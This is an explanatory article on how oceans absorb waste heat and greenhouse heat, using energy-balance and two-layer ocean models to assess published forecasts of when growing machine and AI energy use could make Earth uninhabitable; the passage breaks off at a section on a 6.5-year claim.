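# Oceans as coolant, feedstock and thermal buffer for machine industry

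## Heat, power and the ocean: the quantities involved

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it to space. At the present scale of industry, this waste heat has almost no effect on the climate, but it could have a large effect if industry kept growing for long enough. Such growth would most likely come from a machine industry, meaning mines, factories, power plants and data centres that AI systems and robots run and expand with little human labour. Its machines could build more machines as fast as materials and power allow, so its growth would not be limited by the slow growth of a human workforce.

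Oceans could either lengthen or shorten the time a planet stays habitable under a fast-growing machine industry. They absorb heat, which delays surface warming. But they also give the industry an easy place to dump heat and a supply of water, hydrogen and fusion fuel, which could help it grow until the planet is too hot.

### Why energy use becomes heat

A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is one joule per second. World energy use is measured in terawatts (TW), or trillions of watts, and the main flows of heat in the climate are measured in petawatts (PW), or thousands of terawatts. Energy statistics usually use exajoules (EJ) a year. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and one exajoule a year equals a steady 0.032 TW.

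A power station that burns fuel or splits atoms turns only part of the energy into electricity. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_H and rejects it at T_C can convert at most 1 − T_C/T_H of that heat into work. Between 800 and 300 kelvin, this thermodynamic limit is 62%, and real plants convert less. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), Phil MacDonald of the energy think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat.

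The remaining third also turns into heat after doing something useful. A car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it, and the electricity that enters a computer chip leaves it as heat almost at once. A more efficient chip does more computing per joule, but the joule still ends up as heat. Small amounts of energy are stored for a while, for example in the chemical bonds of refined metals, or leave the planet as light. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) therefore treats waste heat as equal to energy use, which seems reasonable at this level of precision.

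The extra heat that industry adds to the planet depends on its energy source. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so their waste heat is extra. Wind and hydroelectric plants use energy that sunlight had already delivered and that would have become heat anyway. Solar panels fall in between, because a dark panel absorbs light that the ground or the clouds would have reflected. For perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives extra heat equal to 30% of the power collected, which they regard as a lower bound for real panels. Solar power on Earth cannot exceed the roughly 173 PW of sunlight that the planet intercepts. Fusion's fuel is finite, but its power has no comparable limit, so a fusion-powered industry is the more worrying case.

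### Earth's energy budget

Space is a vacuum, so no wind or water can carry heat away from Earth. Infrared radiation is the only exit. Its strength follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If Earth's surface warmed by 1%, or about 3 degrees, it would radiate about 4% more. Balbi and Lingam write the balance for each square metre of the planet as

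S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight arriving at Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,360 watts per square metre. Dividing by four averages the light that falls on Earth's disc over the whole sphere. A is the share of it that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and Q is waste heat. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the surface temperature and τ describes how easily the surface's radiation escapes through the atmosphere. Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre of sunlight. A surface at the present average of 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, emits about 390, so τ is about 0.61. More greenhouse gas lowers τ, and more industry raises Q. In both cases T must rise until the two sides match again.

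Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre today. Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) starts from a world energy demand of 633 EJ a year, which is 20 TW spread over Earth's 510 trillion square metres. The Energy Institute, which leaves out fuels that are not traded commercially, counts 600 EJ for 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 655 EJ, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). All three totals give the same rounded value of Q.

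| Flow of heat | Watts per square metre | Whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 0.04 | 20 TW |
| Radioactive decay inside Earth | 0.07 | 38 TW |
| Greenhouse forcing from human activity | 2.7 | 1.4 PW |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 238 | 121 PW |

Greenhouse forcing is the imbalance that the added gases would cause if the surface had not yet warmed in response. It is nearly 70 times the heat from energy use, while absorbed sunlight is about 6,000 times the heat from energy use. According to the balance equation, present energy use warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam consider such results too low because the equation omits atmospheric changes that would add to the warming, but even several hundredths of a degree would be hard to notice. In large, dense cities, however, waste heat already contributes noticeably to local warming.

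One way around the limit, suggested in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), is to move AI data centres and other heavy energy users into space, where radiators could shed the heat directly. The budget above still applies to any industry on Earth, wherever it releases its heat.

### The ocean as a store of heat

The balance equation gives the temperature at which warming stops, but not how long the warming takes. That depends mostly on the ocean's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. Warming seawater by one degree takes about 4,000 joules per kilogram, as LibreTexts' *The Oceanic Heat Budget* explains. The ocean's mass is about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, which also follows from Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for its deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Multiplying the two gives a heat capacity of about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree.

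If all the heat from present energy use went into the sea and stayed there, the sea would take about 9,000 years to warm by one degree. With all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, also retained in the sea, the same warming would take a year and a half.

The ocean's heat capacity is about 1,000 times that of the atmosphere, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Most of the difference comes from the ocean's greater mass, which is some 270 times that of the atmosphere. Water also holds about four times as much heat per kilogram as air.

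It would be a mistake, however, to treat the ocean as one well-stirred tank. A kettle heats water from below, and the warm water rises and mixes with the rest. The Sun heats the sea from above, where warm water is lighter and stays on top. Three layers result:

- The mixed layer is the top 50 to 100 metres, which the wind stirs. It warms within years.
- The thermocline lies beneath it. Temperature drops quickly with depth there, and this separates the warm surface water from the cold water below. According to the Wikipedia article *Ocean heat content*, it is semi-permanent in the tropics, varies in temperate regions and is shallow or absent near the poles.
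- The deep ocean is the cold remainder and most of the volume. It exchanges heat with the surface over centuries.

The sea is about 3.7 kilometres deep on average, so the mixed layer accounts for only 1 to 3% of its heat capacity. Even so, that layer can store about 14 to 28 times as much heat per degree as all the air above it. Heat reaches the water below slowly, so an industry that grows quickly may overheat the surface long before the deep water absorbs its share of the heat.

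### Two thresholds of uninhabitable heat

"Uninhabitable" could mean anything from failing harvests to boiling seas. Two thresholds cover most of that range: one for the human body, at about 12 degrees of global warming, and one for the planet's water, at about 42 degrees.

The lower threshold comes from *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010). A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through the skin, which the body keeps at 35 °C or below. The body's ability to do this depends on the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a well-ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. This reading reflects both heat and humidity, and is the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweating no longer removes heat, however fit the person or strong the wind. The body then warms from within,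 and a few hours of this are dangerous.

Sherwood and Huber examined weather data for 1999 to 2008 and found that the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 31 °C anywhere. The yearly peak in a typical place was 26 to 27 °C. They then ran a climate model at several levels of carbon dioxide. The peaks rose by about 0.75 degrees for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm less than higher latitudes. At that rate, about 7 degrees of global warming would raise the peaks by 5 degrees and bring the first places to 35 °C. Global warming of 11 to 12 degrees would raise the peaks by 8.5 degrees and bring typical places to 35 °C. The affected zones would then include the places where most people now live.

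Serious trouble would start well before 12 degrees of warming. The 35 °C wet-bulb limit assumes a person who is naked, soaked, shaded and at rest in a gale. In climate-chamber tests summarised in the 2026 review *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, body temperature often starts to climb at wet-bulb values of 30 to 31 °C, with ordinary indoor air movement and light activity. Newer climate models also project extreme heat sooner than older ones did. The 2023 study *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that, in these models, parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia occasionally reach 35 °C at only 3 to 4 degrees of global warming. People also depend on other species, and Balbi and Lingam set a lower threshold of 6 degrees, based on ecological modelling by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw in which rapid warming of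 about that size collapsed global biodiversity.

Sherwood and Huber concede that air conditioning might keep people alive beyond the limit, but doubt that billions of poor people could afford it. Affordability matters less here, since a world with enough power to overheat itself would presumably have enough to cool its buildings. Their other objections still apply. Cooled rooms would not protect outdoor workers, most livestock or wild ecosystems, and a power cut would become deadly. So 12 degrees is best read as the point at which much of the land becomes lethal to people without machines to protect them.

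The upper threshold depends less on human biology. In a moist greenhouse, the upper atmosphere becomes wet and the planet slowly loses its water to space. Climate modellers, beginning with James Kasting and colleagues in 1993, estimate that this starts at an average surface temperature of about 330 kelvin (57 °C), give or take 10 kelvin. Balbi and Lingam subtract today's 288 kelvin to get 42 degrees of warming, which they adopt as a general limit for life that needs liquid water. The 10-kelvin margin puts the threshold between 32 and 52 degrees of warming. Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit higher, at the boiling point of water, but a planet would become uninhabitable for people well before that.

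### Growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. Power use that starts at P₀ and grows at a yearly rate r reaches P₀e^(rt) after t years and doubles about every 0.69/r years.

World energy supply grew by 1.4% a year in the decade to 2025, according to the Energy Institute. At that rate it doubles about every 50 years, so the present 20 TW would become 80 TW in a century. After 500 years, or ten doublings, industry would use about 20 PW. This is 40 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, a sixth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

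Computing already grows much faster, though from a small base. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity at 1.5% in 2024 and the growth of its power demand at 15% a year over the last five years. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts growth for all data centres at 17% in 2025. At 15% a year, demand doubles in just under five years, so ten doublings take about half a century. Such growth may not last or spread from data centres to mines and factories, but it might if a machine industry could build all of its own parts.

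Under exponential growth, the date when industry reaches a given power depends heavily on the growth rate and very little on the starting point. The time to reach a power P from P₀ at growth rate r is ln(P/P₀)/r. Cutting waste heat to a tenth for the same output would postpone a given level of heating by about 165 years at 1.4% annual growth, but by only 15 years at 15%. A steadily growing industry also releases as much heat in each doubling time as in its entire history before, so a store that took in all of that heat would go from half full to full in a single doubling time, whatever its size.

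## Greenhouse warming: how the ocean delays it today

Earth already absorbs more heat than it radiates, and about nine-tenths of the surplus goes into the ocean. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of this surplus, but waste heat would warm seawater in much the same way, so present warming is the best available test of how well the ocean buffers heat. On current figures, the ocean delays surface warming by roughly 30 years, far less than one might expect from its enormous heat capacity.

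### How much heat the sea is taking up

Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that it averaged 1.12 watts per square metre from 2013 to 2025 (90% range 0.78 to 1.46), up from 0.40 from 1976 to 1995. Over the whole planet, the recent average comes to about 570 TW, nearly 30 times world energy use.

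Scientists measure the imbalance in two ways. Since March 2000, the CERES satellite instruments have recorded the sunlight Earth reflects and the infrared it emits. The imbalance is a small difference between very large flows, so a calibration error of even 1% would swamp it. The satellite team therefore uses ocean data to set the average level of its record. The satellites are much better at measuring how the imbalance changes over time.

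The other method is to measure the ocean's temperature. Argo, an international programme, keeps thousands of robotic floats at sea. About every ten days, a float sinks to around 2,000 metres, measures temperature and salinity on its way up, and sends the readings by satellite. Multiplying the temperature change by the heat capacity of the water gives the heat gained. Before Argo, most readings came from instruments that ships lowered or dropped overboard, which left large parts of the ocean unsampled. Argo's wider coverage makes estimates from about 2005 onwards more reliable.

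*Ocean Heat Content Sets Another Record in 2025*, by Pan, Cheng and colleagues, reports that the upper 2,000 metres of the ocean gained about 23 zettajoules (ZJ, each 1,000 exajoules) in 2025, give or take 8. This equals about 37 years of world energy use, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals 2025 Sets New Ocean Heat Content Record* (2026). The same heat would warm the air by about 4 degrees if it were confined there. Surface temperature alone can be a poor guide to how much heat the planet is gaining. Even as the ocean gained this heat, its surface was 0.12 degrees cooler in 2025 than in 2024 because La Niña, part of a natural cycle in the Pacific, brought cold water up.

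The figure for a single year is fairly uncertain. Three other datasets show 2025 gains of 13, 20 and 70 ZJ, although the lowest figure uses data only to June and the highest relies on preliminary data. Over longer periods the datasets agree well, with all four showing gains of between 11 and 13 ZJ a year for 2007 to 2025. In the main dataset that Pan and colleagues use, the rate was only 2.9 ZJ a year between 1958 and 1985.

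Of the heat that Earth gained from 1971 to 2018, 91% went into the ocean, 5% into the land, 3% into melting and warming ice, and 1% into the air. The ocean estimate is less certain below 2,000 metres, where measurements are sparse and Forster and colleagues assume a constant rate of warming. They also lack up-to-date figures for land, ice and air for 2021 to 2025, so they assume the ocean's share is still 91% and scale up its gain to get the total. Their latest totals therefore cannot show whether that share has changed.

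The imbalance grew from about 0.6 watts per square metre in the mid-2000s to 1.3 in recent years, according to researchers writing for UNSW (2025), an Australian university. It is now almost double what climate models predicted, according to an Eos summary of work by Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues. From 2001 to 2025 it rose by 0.44 watts per square metre per decade in the satellite record and by 0.30 in the ocean record, though the error ranges overlap. Explanations include more greenhouse gas, less of the air pollution that reflects sunlight, and a decline in low cloud. All of these make the planet gain more heat, so the ocean's faster uptake does not mean that it has become a better buffer.

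### A two-layer model

A model with only two layers of water can reproduce much of this behaviour. Jonathan Gregory used such a model in 2000, and later researchers refined it. The upper layer represents the mixed layer plus the land and air, which warm with it, and the lower layer represents the deep ocean.

Suppose that some extra heating F, in watts per square metre, reaches the surface. It might come from greenhouse gases or from machines. The upper layer warms by T degrees and loses heat in two directions:

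- To space, it sheds λT. The feedback parameter λ is the extra heat that Earth radiates for each degree of surface warming.
- To the deep ocean, it passes γ(T − T₀). T₀ is the warming of the deep layer, and γ measures how readily heat moves between the two.

Whatever remains warms the upper layer. The deep layer has no outlet of its own and warms with all the heat it receives. If C and C₀ are the heat capacities of the two layers, the equations are

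C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T₀)

C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

where dT/dt is the rate of warming in degrees per year. Adding the two equations gives the planet's total heat gain, F − λT, which is the energy imbalance.

Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model. Part I*, fitted these equations to twelve full climate models, which simulate the atmosphere and ocean on a three-dimensional grid. In each simulation, carbon dioxide quadrupled overnight and then stayed constant for about 150 years. The researchers obtained F and λ by comparing the imbalance with the surface temperature as the simulated planet warmed. They then used the first ten years to find the speed of the quick response and years 30 to 150 to find that of the slow one. The averages were:

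| Quantity | Average value | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C, upper layer | 7.7 watt-years per square metre per degree | 81 metres of seawater |
| C₀, deep layer | 106 watt-years per square metre per degree | 1,110 metres of seawater |
| λ, loss to space | 1.11 watts per square metre per degree | Feedback parameter |
| γ, loss to the deep | 0.70 watts per square metre per degree | Strength of exchange |

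A watt-year is the energy that one watt delivers in a year, or about 32 million joules. One of the twelve models had an unusually large deep layer, and excluding that model lowers the average for C₀ to 87.

The value of λ is about a third of the 3.3 watts per square metre per degree that the balance equation gives with a fixed atmosphere. As the planet warms, the air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, and clouds change. Together these effects reduce the extra heat lost per degree of warming, so a given amount of heating eventually causes about three times as much warming as the simple balance implies.

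### A sudden step in heating

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.4 watts per square metre. Waste heat would have to reach 1.7 PW, nearly 90 times present energy use, to have the same effect. If this forcing is applied all at once and then held constant, the final warming is F/λ, or 3.1 degrees. The surface approaches it in two stages.

At first the deep ocean is still cold and draws heat from the surface. For each degree of warming, the surface loses 1.11 watts per square metre upwards to space and 0.70 downwards to the deep ocean, 1.81 in total. The surface temperature levels off when these losses match the heating, at a warming of F/1.81, or 1.9 degrees, which is 61% of the final warming. This stage is quick because only the upper layer has to warm. Its characteristic time is C/(λ + γ), or a little over 4 years.

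The slow stage begins as the deep layer warms. The contrast between the layers shrinks, less heat moves down, and the surface has to warm further so that it can radiate the rest to space. According to a formula from Held, Winton and colleagues, in *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming*, this stage has a characteristic time of C₀(λ + γ)/(λγ), or about 250 years. Solving both equations exactly with the average parameters gives

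T = (F/λ)(1 − 0.60e^(−t/4.2) − 0.40e^(−t/250))

with t in years since the step. The table follows both layers through a thousand years.

| Years after the step | Surface warming (degrees) | Share of final warming | Deep-layer warming (degrees) | Heat still entering the sea (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 13% | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 56% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 63% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
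| 100 | 2.2 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 2.9 | 95% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 99% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The surface warms by 1.9 degrees in the first 20 years and by only another 0.3 in the following 80.

The 60% share varies between models. Held and colleagues instantly doubled carbon dioxide in a full climate model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. The surface warmed by about 1.5 degrees, with a characteristic time of about 4 years, and then stayed level until around year 70. Less than half of the model's final warming of about 3.4 degrees came quickly. Held and colleagues suspect that the pause was caused by a weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south.

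Part of the difference also comes from the ocean taking up heat unevenly. While the deep ocean is absorbing heat, the surface warms in a different geographical pattern from the final one, and Earth usually radiates more to space at the same average temperature. Modellers represent this with an efficacy factor that multiplies γ in the first equation. Held and colleagues cite a median of about 1.3 across climate models, with values as high as 2. With the other parameters unchanged, a factor of 1.3 lowers the quick share from 61% to 55%, and a factor of 2 lowers it to 44%. Geoffroy (2012), in the second part of the study, found that the extra factor lets the simple model match both the temperature and the energy imbalance of the full climate models.

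The ocean also delays cooling. Held and colleagues ran a scenario in which carbon dioxide rises until 2100 and then stays constant, and abruptly removed all the added heating at several dates. Most of the surface warming disappeared with a characteristic time of less than 5 years. The deep ocean sustained the rest by returning heat to the surface: about 0.1 degrees after a switch-off in 2000, 0.4 degrees in 2100 and 1.4 degrees in 2300. Waste heat, unlike carbon dioxide, doesn't linger after the machines stop, so a world overheated by its industry could cool its surface substantially within a decade by shutting that industry down. The longer it waited to do so, the more heat the ocean would return to the surface afterward.

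### Why the delay is decades today

The phrase "a delay of centuries" comes from treating the ocean as a single well-stirred tank. A tank with heat capacity C that sheds λ watts per degree of warming completes 63% of its warming in a time C/λ. The whole ocean stores about 350 watt-years per degree for each square metre of Earth's surface. Dividing that by a λ of 1.11 gives a little over 300 years. The same calculation for the mixed layer alone gives about 7 years.

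Neither tank resembles the real ocean. In the two-layer model, the surface reaches 63% of its final warming after about 20 years, because most of the water has not yet begun to warm. The last part of the warming may take longer than 300 years. Chtirkova (2026), in *Analytical insights into the transient climate response*, replaced the two layers with a continuous column of water 2,600 metres deep, the depth the ocean would have if it covered the whole globe. Heat spreads down this column by mixing, and the slowest part of the adjustment has a characteristic time of about 990 years. So "centuries" is right only for the last 40% of the warming, and may be too short even for that.

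Real heating has increased gradually rather than in one step, which changes the delay. Chtirkova found that when heating rises at a constant rate in the current generation of climate models, the surface warms on average at 67% of the rate needed to keep up with its final temperature. It falls another year behind every three years, so after 60 years of steady growth the delay is about 20 years. The delay would level off at roughly 300 years, but only if the heating kept rising for a thousand years or more.

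Measurements also give an estimate of the present delay. Without ocean uptake, the surface would have reached its present temperature when greenhouse heating was 1.12 watts per square metre lower than it is now, a difference equal to the current imbalance. Greenhouse heating has grown by about 0.04 watts per square metre a year since the 1960s, so it passed that level about 28 years ago. The uncertainty in the imbalance gives a range of about 20 to 37 years for the delay.

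The ocean is delaying about one degree of warming. Forster and colleagues estimate that the surface in 2025 was 1.39 degrees warmer than its average for 1850 to 1900. If the present heating of about 2.7 watts per square metre stayed constant, the two-layer model would eventually reach 2.4 degrees of warming. Assuming the deep ocean has hardly warmed yet, the model also gives reasonable present values of 1.5 degrees of warming and an imbalance of 1.0 watt per square metre. A heat source that doubled every few years would give the deep ocean even less time to take up its share of the heat.

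This agreement does not guarantee that the model works over longer periods. The fitted deep layer is only 1,110 metres thick, less than a third of the ocean's average depth. Chtirkova explains this by showing that a 150-year simulation mainly tests the top 500 metres or so. She fitted the two-layer equations to the first 150 years of her own column and got parameters in line with the published ones, even though her column was 2,600 metres deep. She finds a long-run γ of about 0.4 rather than 0.7 when she allows for the full depth. Both values can be useful, since heat moves down more easily at first and more slowly later.

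Another weakness is that λ does not stay constant. Nayak, Armour and Battisti (2025), in *Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections*, tuned the two-layer model to four full climate models' simulations of the past and compared its forecasts for this century with theirs. The average forecast was close in three cases and about 0.4 degrees too low in the fourth. Even some of the good forecasts were good because errors in λ and in ocean uptake cancelled. Chtirkova's column also fits real data poorly. With plausible values, its imbalance rises by 0.1 watts per square metre per decade, while the satellite record she uses shows about 0.45. It also gives 2.6 degrees of warming so far, well above the observed value. The simple models can therefore distinguish a delay of decades from one of centuries, but they cannot predict a date to within a few years.

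### What the stored heat does

Heat in the sea also does damage by raising sea level, because seawater expands by very roughly one part in 6,000 for each degree of warming. At the recent heating rate of about 11 ZJ a year, expansion raises sea level by a little over a millimetre a year, not counting melting ice. Warming the entire ocean by one degree would raise sea level by about 0.6 metres. Expansion continues long after the surface temperature has almost levelled off. In the example above, the sea is still taking up 0.9 watts per square metre a century after the step.

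Forster and colleagues report that the number of days with marine heatwaves, which are spells of unusually warm water, more than tripled between 1991 and 2025. About 14% of the ocean's area held more heat in 2025 than in any other year since 1958, according to Pan and colleagues. Warmer water evaporates faster, which adds to heavy rainfall and helps tropical storms strengthen quickly.

The warming is strongest in roughly the top 500 metres, where it makes the water even less dense than the water below and so strengthens the ocean's layering. This harms marine life because warm water holds less oxygen and stronger layering slows the mixing that carries oxygen down from the surface. Slower mixing also brings up fewer nutrients, so the plankton that feed much of the sea have less to grow on.

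Stronger layering could also weaken the buffer by reducing the mixing that carries heat down. Poletti, Frierson and Armour compared doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide in ten climate models. In two of them, quadrupling caused much more than twice as much warming as doubling. This was partly because heat stayed at shallower depths, which reduced the ocean's effective heat capacity, and partly because of a weaker feedback as low cloud declined. The other eight models did not show such a large excess, so the effect is possible but not established.

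Weaker ocean mixing would matter most under heating that could make Earth uninhabitable. At the present feedback parameter, 12 degrees of warming would take about 13 watts per square metre, twice the heating in the experiments that quadruple carbon dioxide. Natural mixing would probably weaken as the heating increased, so the ocean might store less heat for each degree of surface warming than the fitted parameters imply, which would shorten the delay. Pumps could in principle force the water to mix.

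## Forecasts of uninhabitable heat from energy use

Since the 1960s, scientists have calculated how long energy use could grow before its heat made Earth uninhabitable. Recent estimates range from 67 to about 1,000 years, mostly because they assume different growth rates. These calculations use forms of the balance equation, so they leave out how the ocean delays warming. A 2026 forecast of less than 6.5 years is about greenhouse warming of 1.5 degrees and has little to do with heat from machines.

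### From Budyko to Murphy

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat from energy use would be comparable to the heat from sunlight in less than 200 years. The world used 4.95 TW in 1965 (Gurovich 2026, *Kardashev's Conundrum*), and Earth absorbs 121 PW of sunlight. Growth of 5% a year, roughly the rate of the 1960s, would bring energy use level with absorbed sunlight in about two centuries.

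In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner took up the problem in a study of population growth and expansion into space. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to it after a 2007 seminar on climate change, according to Common Dreams' *Other Global Warming* (2009). He had often discussed with Carl Sagan the idea that a lasting civilisation must live on the energy of its star. Chaisson published his calculation in 2008. According to *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post about the calculation, 10 degrees of warming is about 450 years away even without a human-caused greenhouse effect. In the balance equation, this corresponds to average growth of about 1.5% a year.

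In 2009, the climate scientist Mark Flanner mapped the heat released by energy use so that climate models could include it. Skeptical Science's *Waste heat vs greenhouse warming* reports his global average as 0.028 watts per square metre, about 1% of greenhouse forcing. But energy use is very uneven. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the US atmospheric research consortium UCAR, gives his averages as 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, which is 24 times the global average. Winds would spread much of the heat, but if this pattern persisted, industrial regions would probably become dangerously hot before the planet as a whole did.

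The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), assumed that energy use grows 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical rate and means a tenfold increase every century. Starting from 18 TW, industry would use about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200. The resulting heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

Murphy meant this to show that growth has to stop, and he calls it implausible that waste heat will ever become a real concern. He expects energy use to peak, possibly within decades, because population growth is slowing and fossil fuels are finite. These are good reasons to doubt that today's economy will grow for another four centuries, but they apply less well to a machine industry running on fusion, which would need few human workers and no fossil fuel.

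### About a thousand years at 1% growth

Balbi and Lingam pay more attention to what living things can survive, hence their thresholds of 6 and 42 degrees. To find the warming, they compare the energy balance with and without industry. If the atmosphere stays the same, τ cancels out, which leaves

ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/(S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

where ΔT is the warming, T₀ is today's 288 kelvin, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. For example, waste heat of 42 watts per square metre adds 18% to the 238 that Earth absorbs from the Sun. The fourth root of 1.18 is about 1.042, so the surface warms by 4.2%, or 12 degrees.

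With exponential growth from today's 20 TW, the formula gives the following times.

| Warming | Waste heat needed | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 10 PW | 630 | 310 |
| 12 degrees | 22 PW | 700 | 350 |
| 42 degrees | 88 PW | 840 | 420 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, so for Earth some of that time has already passed. The choice of temperature threshold makes little difference to the timing, because reaching 42 degrees takes more than eight times as much heat as reaching 6 degrees, which is only about three further doublings.

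The formula has no term for heat storage, so it gives the final surface temperature for each level of industrial power as if warming were immediate. The ocean would absorb heat and delay the warming, so the real dates would be somewhat later.

Holding the atmosphere fixed biases the result the other way. With the feedback parameter from the two-layer model, 12 degrees of warming requires only 6.8 PW. At 1% growth, industry would reach that level after about 580 years instead of 700. This feedback parameter comes from simulations with much less warming, so the figure is rough. At slow growth rates, though, ignoring feedbacks probably causes a larger error than ignoring the ocean.

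### The 67-year "Kelvin limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith get a far shorter time, mainly by assuming faster growth. Their "Kelvin limit" is the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 373 kelvin, or 100 °C. They write the time needed as t = k/r, with

k = ln{(P_a/D₀) × [(T₂/T₀)⁴ − 1]}

Here P_a is the sunlight Earth absorbs, D₀ is present energy use, T₂ is 373 kelvin and T₀ is a baseline temperature. P_a is about 6,050 times D₀, and the term in square brackets is about 3.6, so industry has to grow about 22,000-fold, to 435 PW, to reach the limit. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. With k = 10, the limit is 1,000 years away at 1% growth, 333 years at 3%, and 67 years at 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's power demand.

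Nachtrieb and Smith use the wrong baseline temperature. They derive it from absorbed sunlight alone, which gives 255 kelvin, the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, mostly from cold air several kilometres up. Greenhouse gases keep the surface at 288 kelvin, so it is 85 degrees from boiling, not 118. With the correct baseline and the same atmosphere, boiling takes 220 PW, about half as much heat as they calculated. Murphy avoided the mistake by calculating the radiating temperature and then adding 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect, which gives about 260 PW. At 15% growth the correction hardly matters, because halving the heat brings the date forward by less than five years.

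*The Kelvin Limit*, a 2026 blog post, points out that 67 years is an upper bound on how long Earth would remain habitable for people, and that this bound holds only if all energy use grows at 15% a year.

That condition is the weakest part of the forecast. The starting demand covers all the world's energy, including transport, heating and heavy industry, but the growth rate is for AI alone. (The blog post wrongly assumes that the starting demand is for data centres only.) AI used only about 0.05 TW of electricity in 2024, and even this figure may be too high, since the underlying chart shows the capacity of all data centres. If the 15% annual growth applied only to AI, its demand would take about 40 years to reach the 20 TW at which the calculation starts.

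The table below shows the effect of each change. All rows assume growth of 15% a year, and none includes the ocean's delay.

| Threshold and method | Heat needed | Years if all energy use grows | Years if only AI grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C, from 255 kelvin (Nachtrieb and Smith) | 435 PW | 67 | 107 |
| 100 °C, from 288 kelvin | 220 PW | 62 | 102 |
| 42 degrees of warming | 88 PW | 56 | 96 |
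| 12 degrees of warming | 22 PW | 47 | 86 |
| 12 degrees, with climate feedbacks | 6.8 PW | 39 | 79 |

The high threshold makes the forecast time too long, but the high starting point shortens it, so the errors partly cancel. If AI's power demand grew by 15% every year, it would produce enough heat for 12 degrees of warming in about 80 years, not far from the published 67.

Nachtrieb and Smith also simulated AI's demand growing at 15% and all other demand at 2%, with heat having no effect on growth. In this simulation, industry keeps expanding until the sea's deuterium runs out around 2200, about 70 years after AI alone would have passed their Kelvin limit.

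### Whether the growth is really exponential

All these dates depend on energy use growing at a constant percentage, which the historical record only weakly supports. Gurovich fitted both exponential and linear growth to world energy use from 1965 to 2024. The best exponential fit was growth of 2.01% a year, and the best linear fit was an increase of 0.244 TW a year. Each accounted for 98.7% of the variation.

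At 2.01% annual growth, industry would produce the 22 PW needed for 12 degrees of warming in about 350 years, compared with about 88,000 years if growth is linear. Sixty years of data aren't enough to distinguish exponential from linear growth. The slowdown from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 1.4% in the last decade looks more like linear growth, since adding the same amount each year means a falling percentage.

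*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) examines ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, and in every one energy use stays below the total sunlight reaching Earth. This also gives some reason to doubt forecasts of uninhabitable heat, but it does not rule such heat out. Non-solar power equal to only an eighth of that sunlight would be enough to cause 12 degrees of warming, which could make much of the land lethal.

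Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow AI's growth, including energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. But none of these is a physical barrier, and the past record comes from an economy that needed people to build and run everything, so it is weak evidence of how fast a machine industry would grow. Forecasts of uninhabitable heat are best read as estimates of the time available if a certain growth rate lasts. They provide almost no evidence that it will.

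### The claim of 6.5 years

The shortest forecast appears in Zhu and Zhu (2026), *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. William Zhu and Lei Zhu argue that heat will breach "critical planetary ecological thresholds" in less than 6.5 years. They calculate this in three steps:

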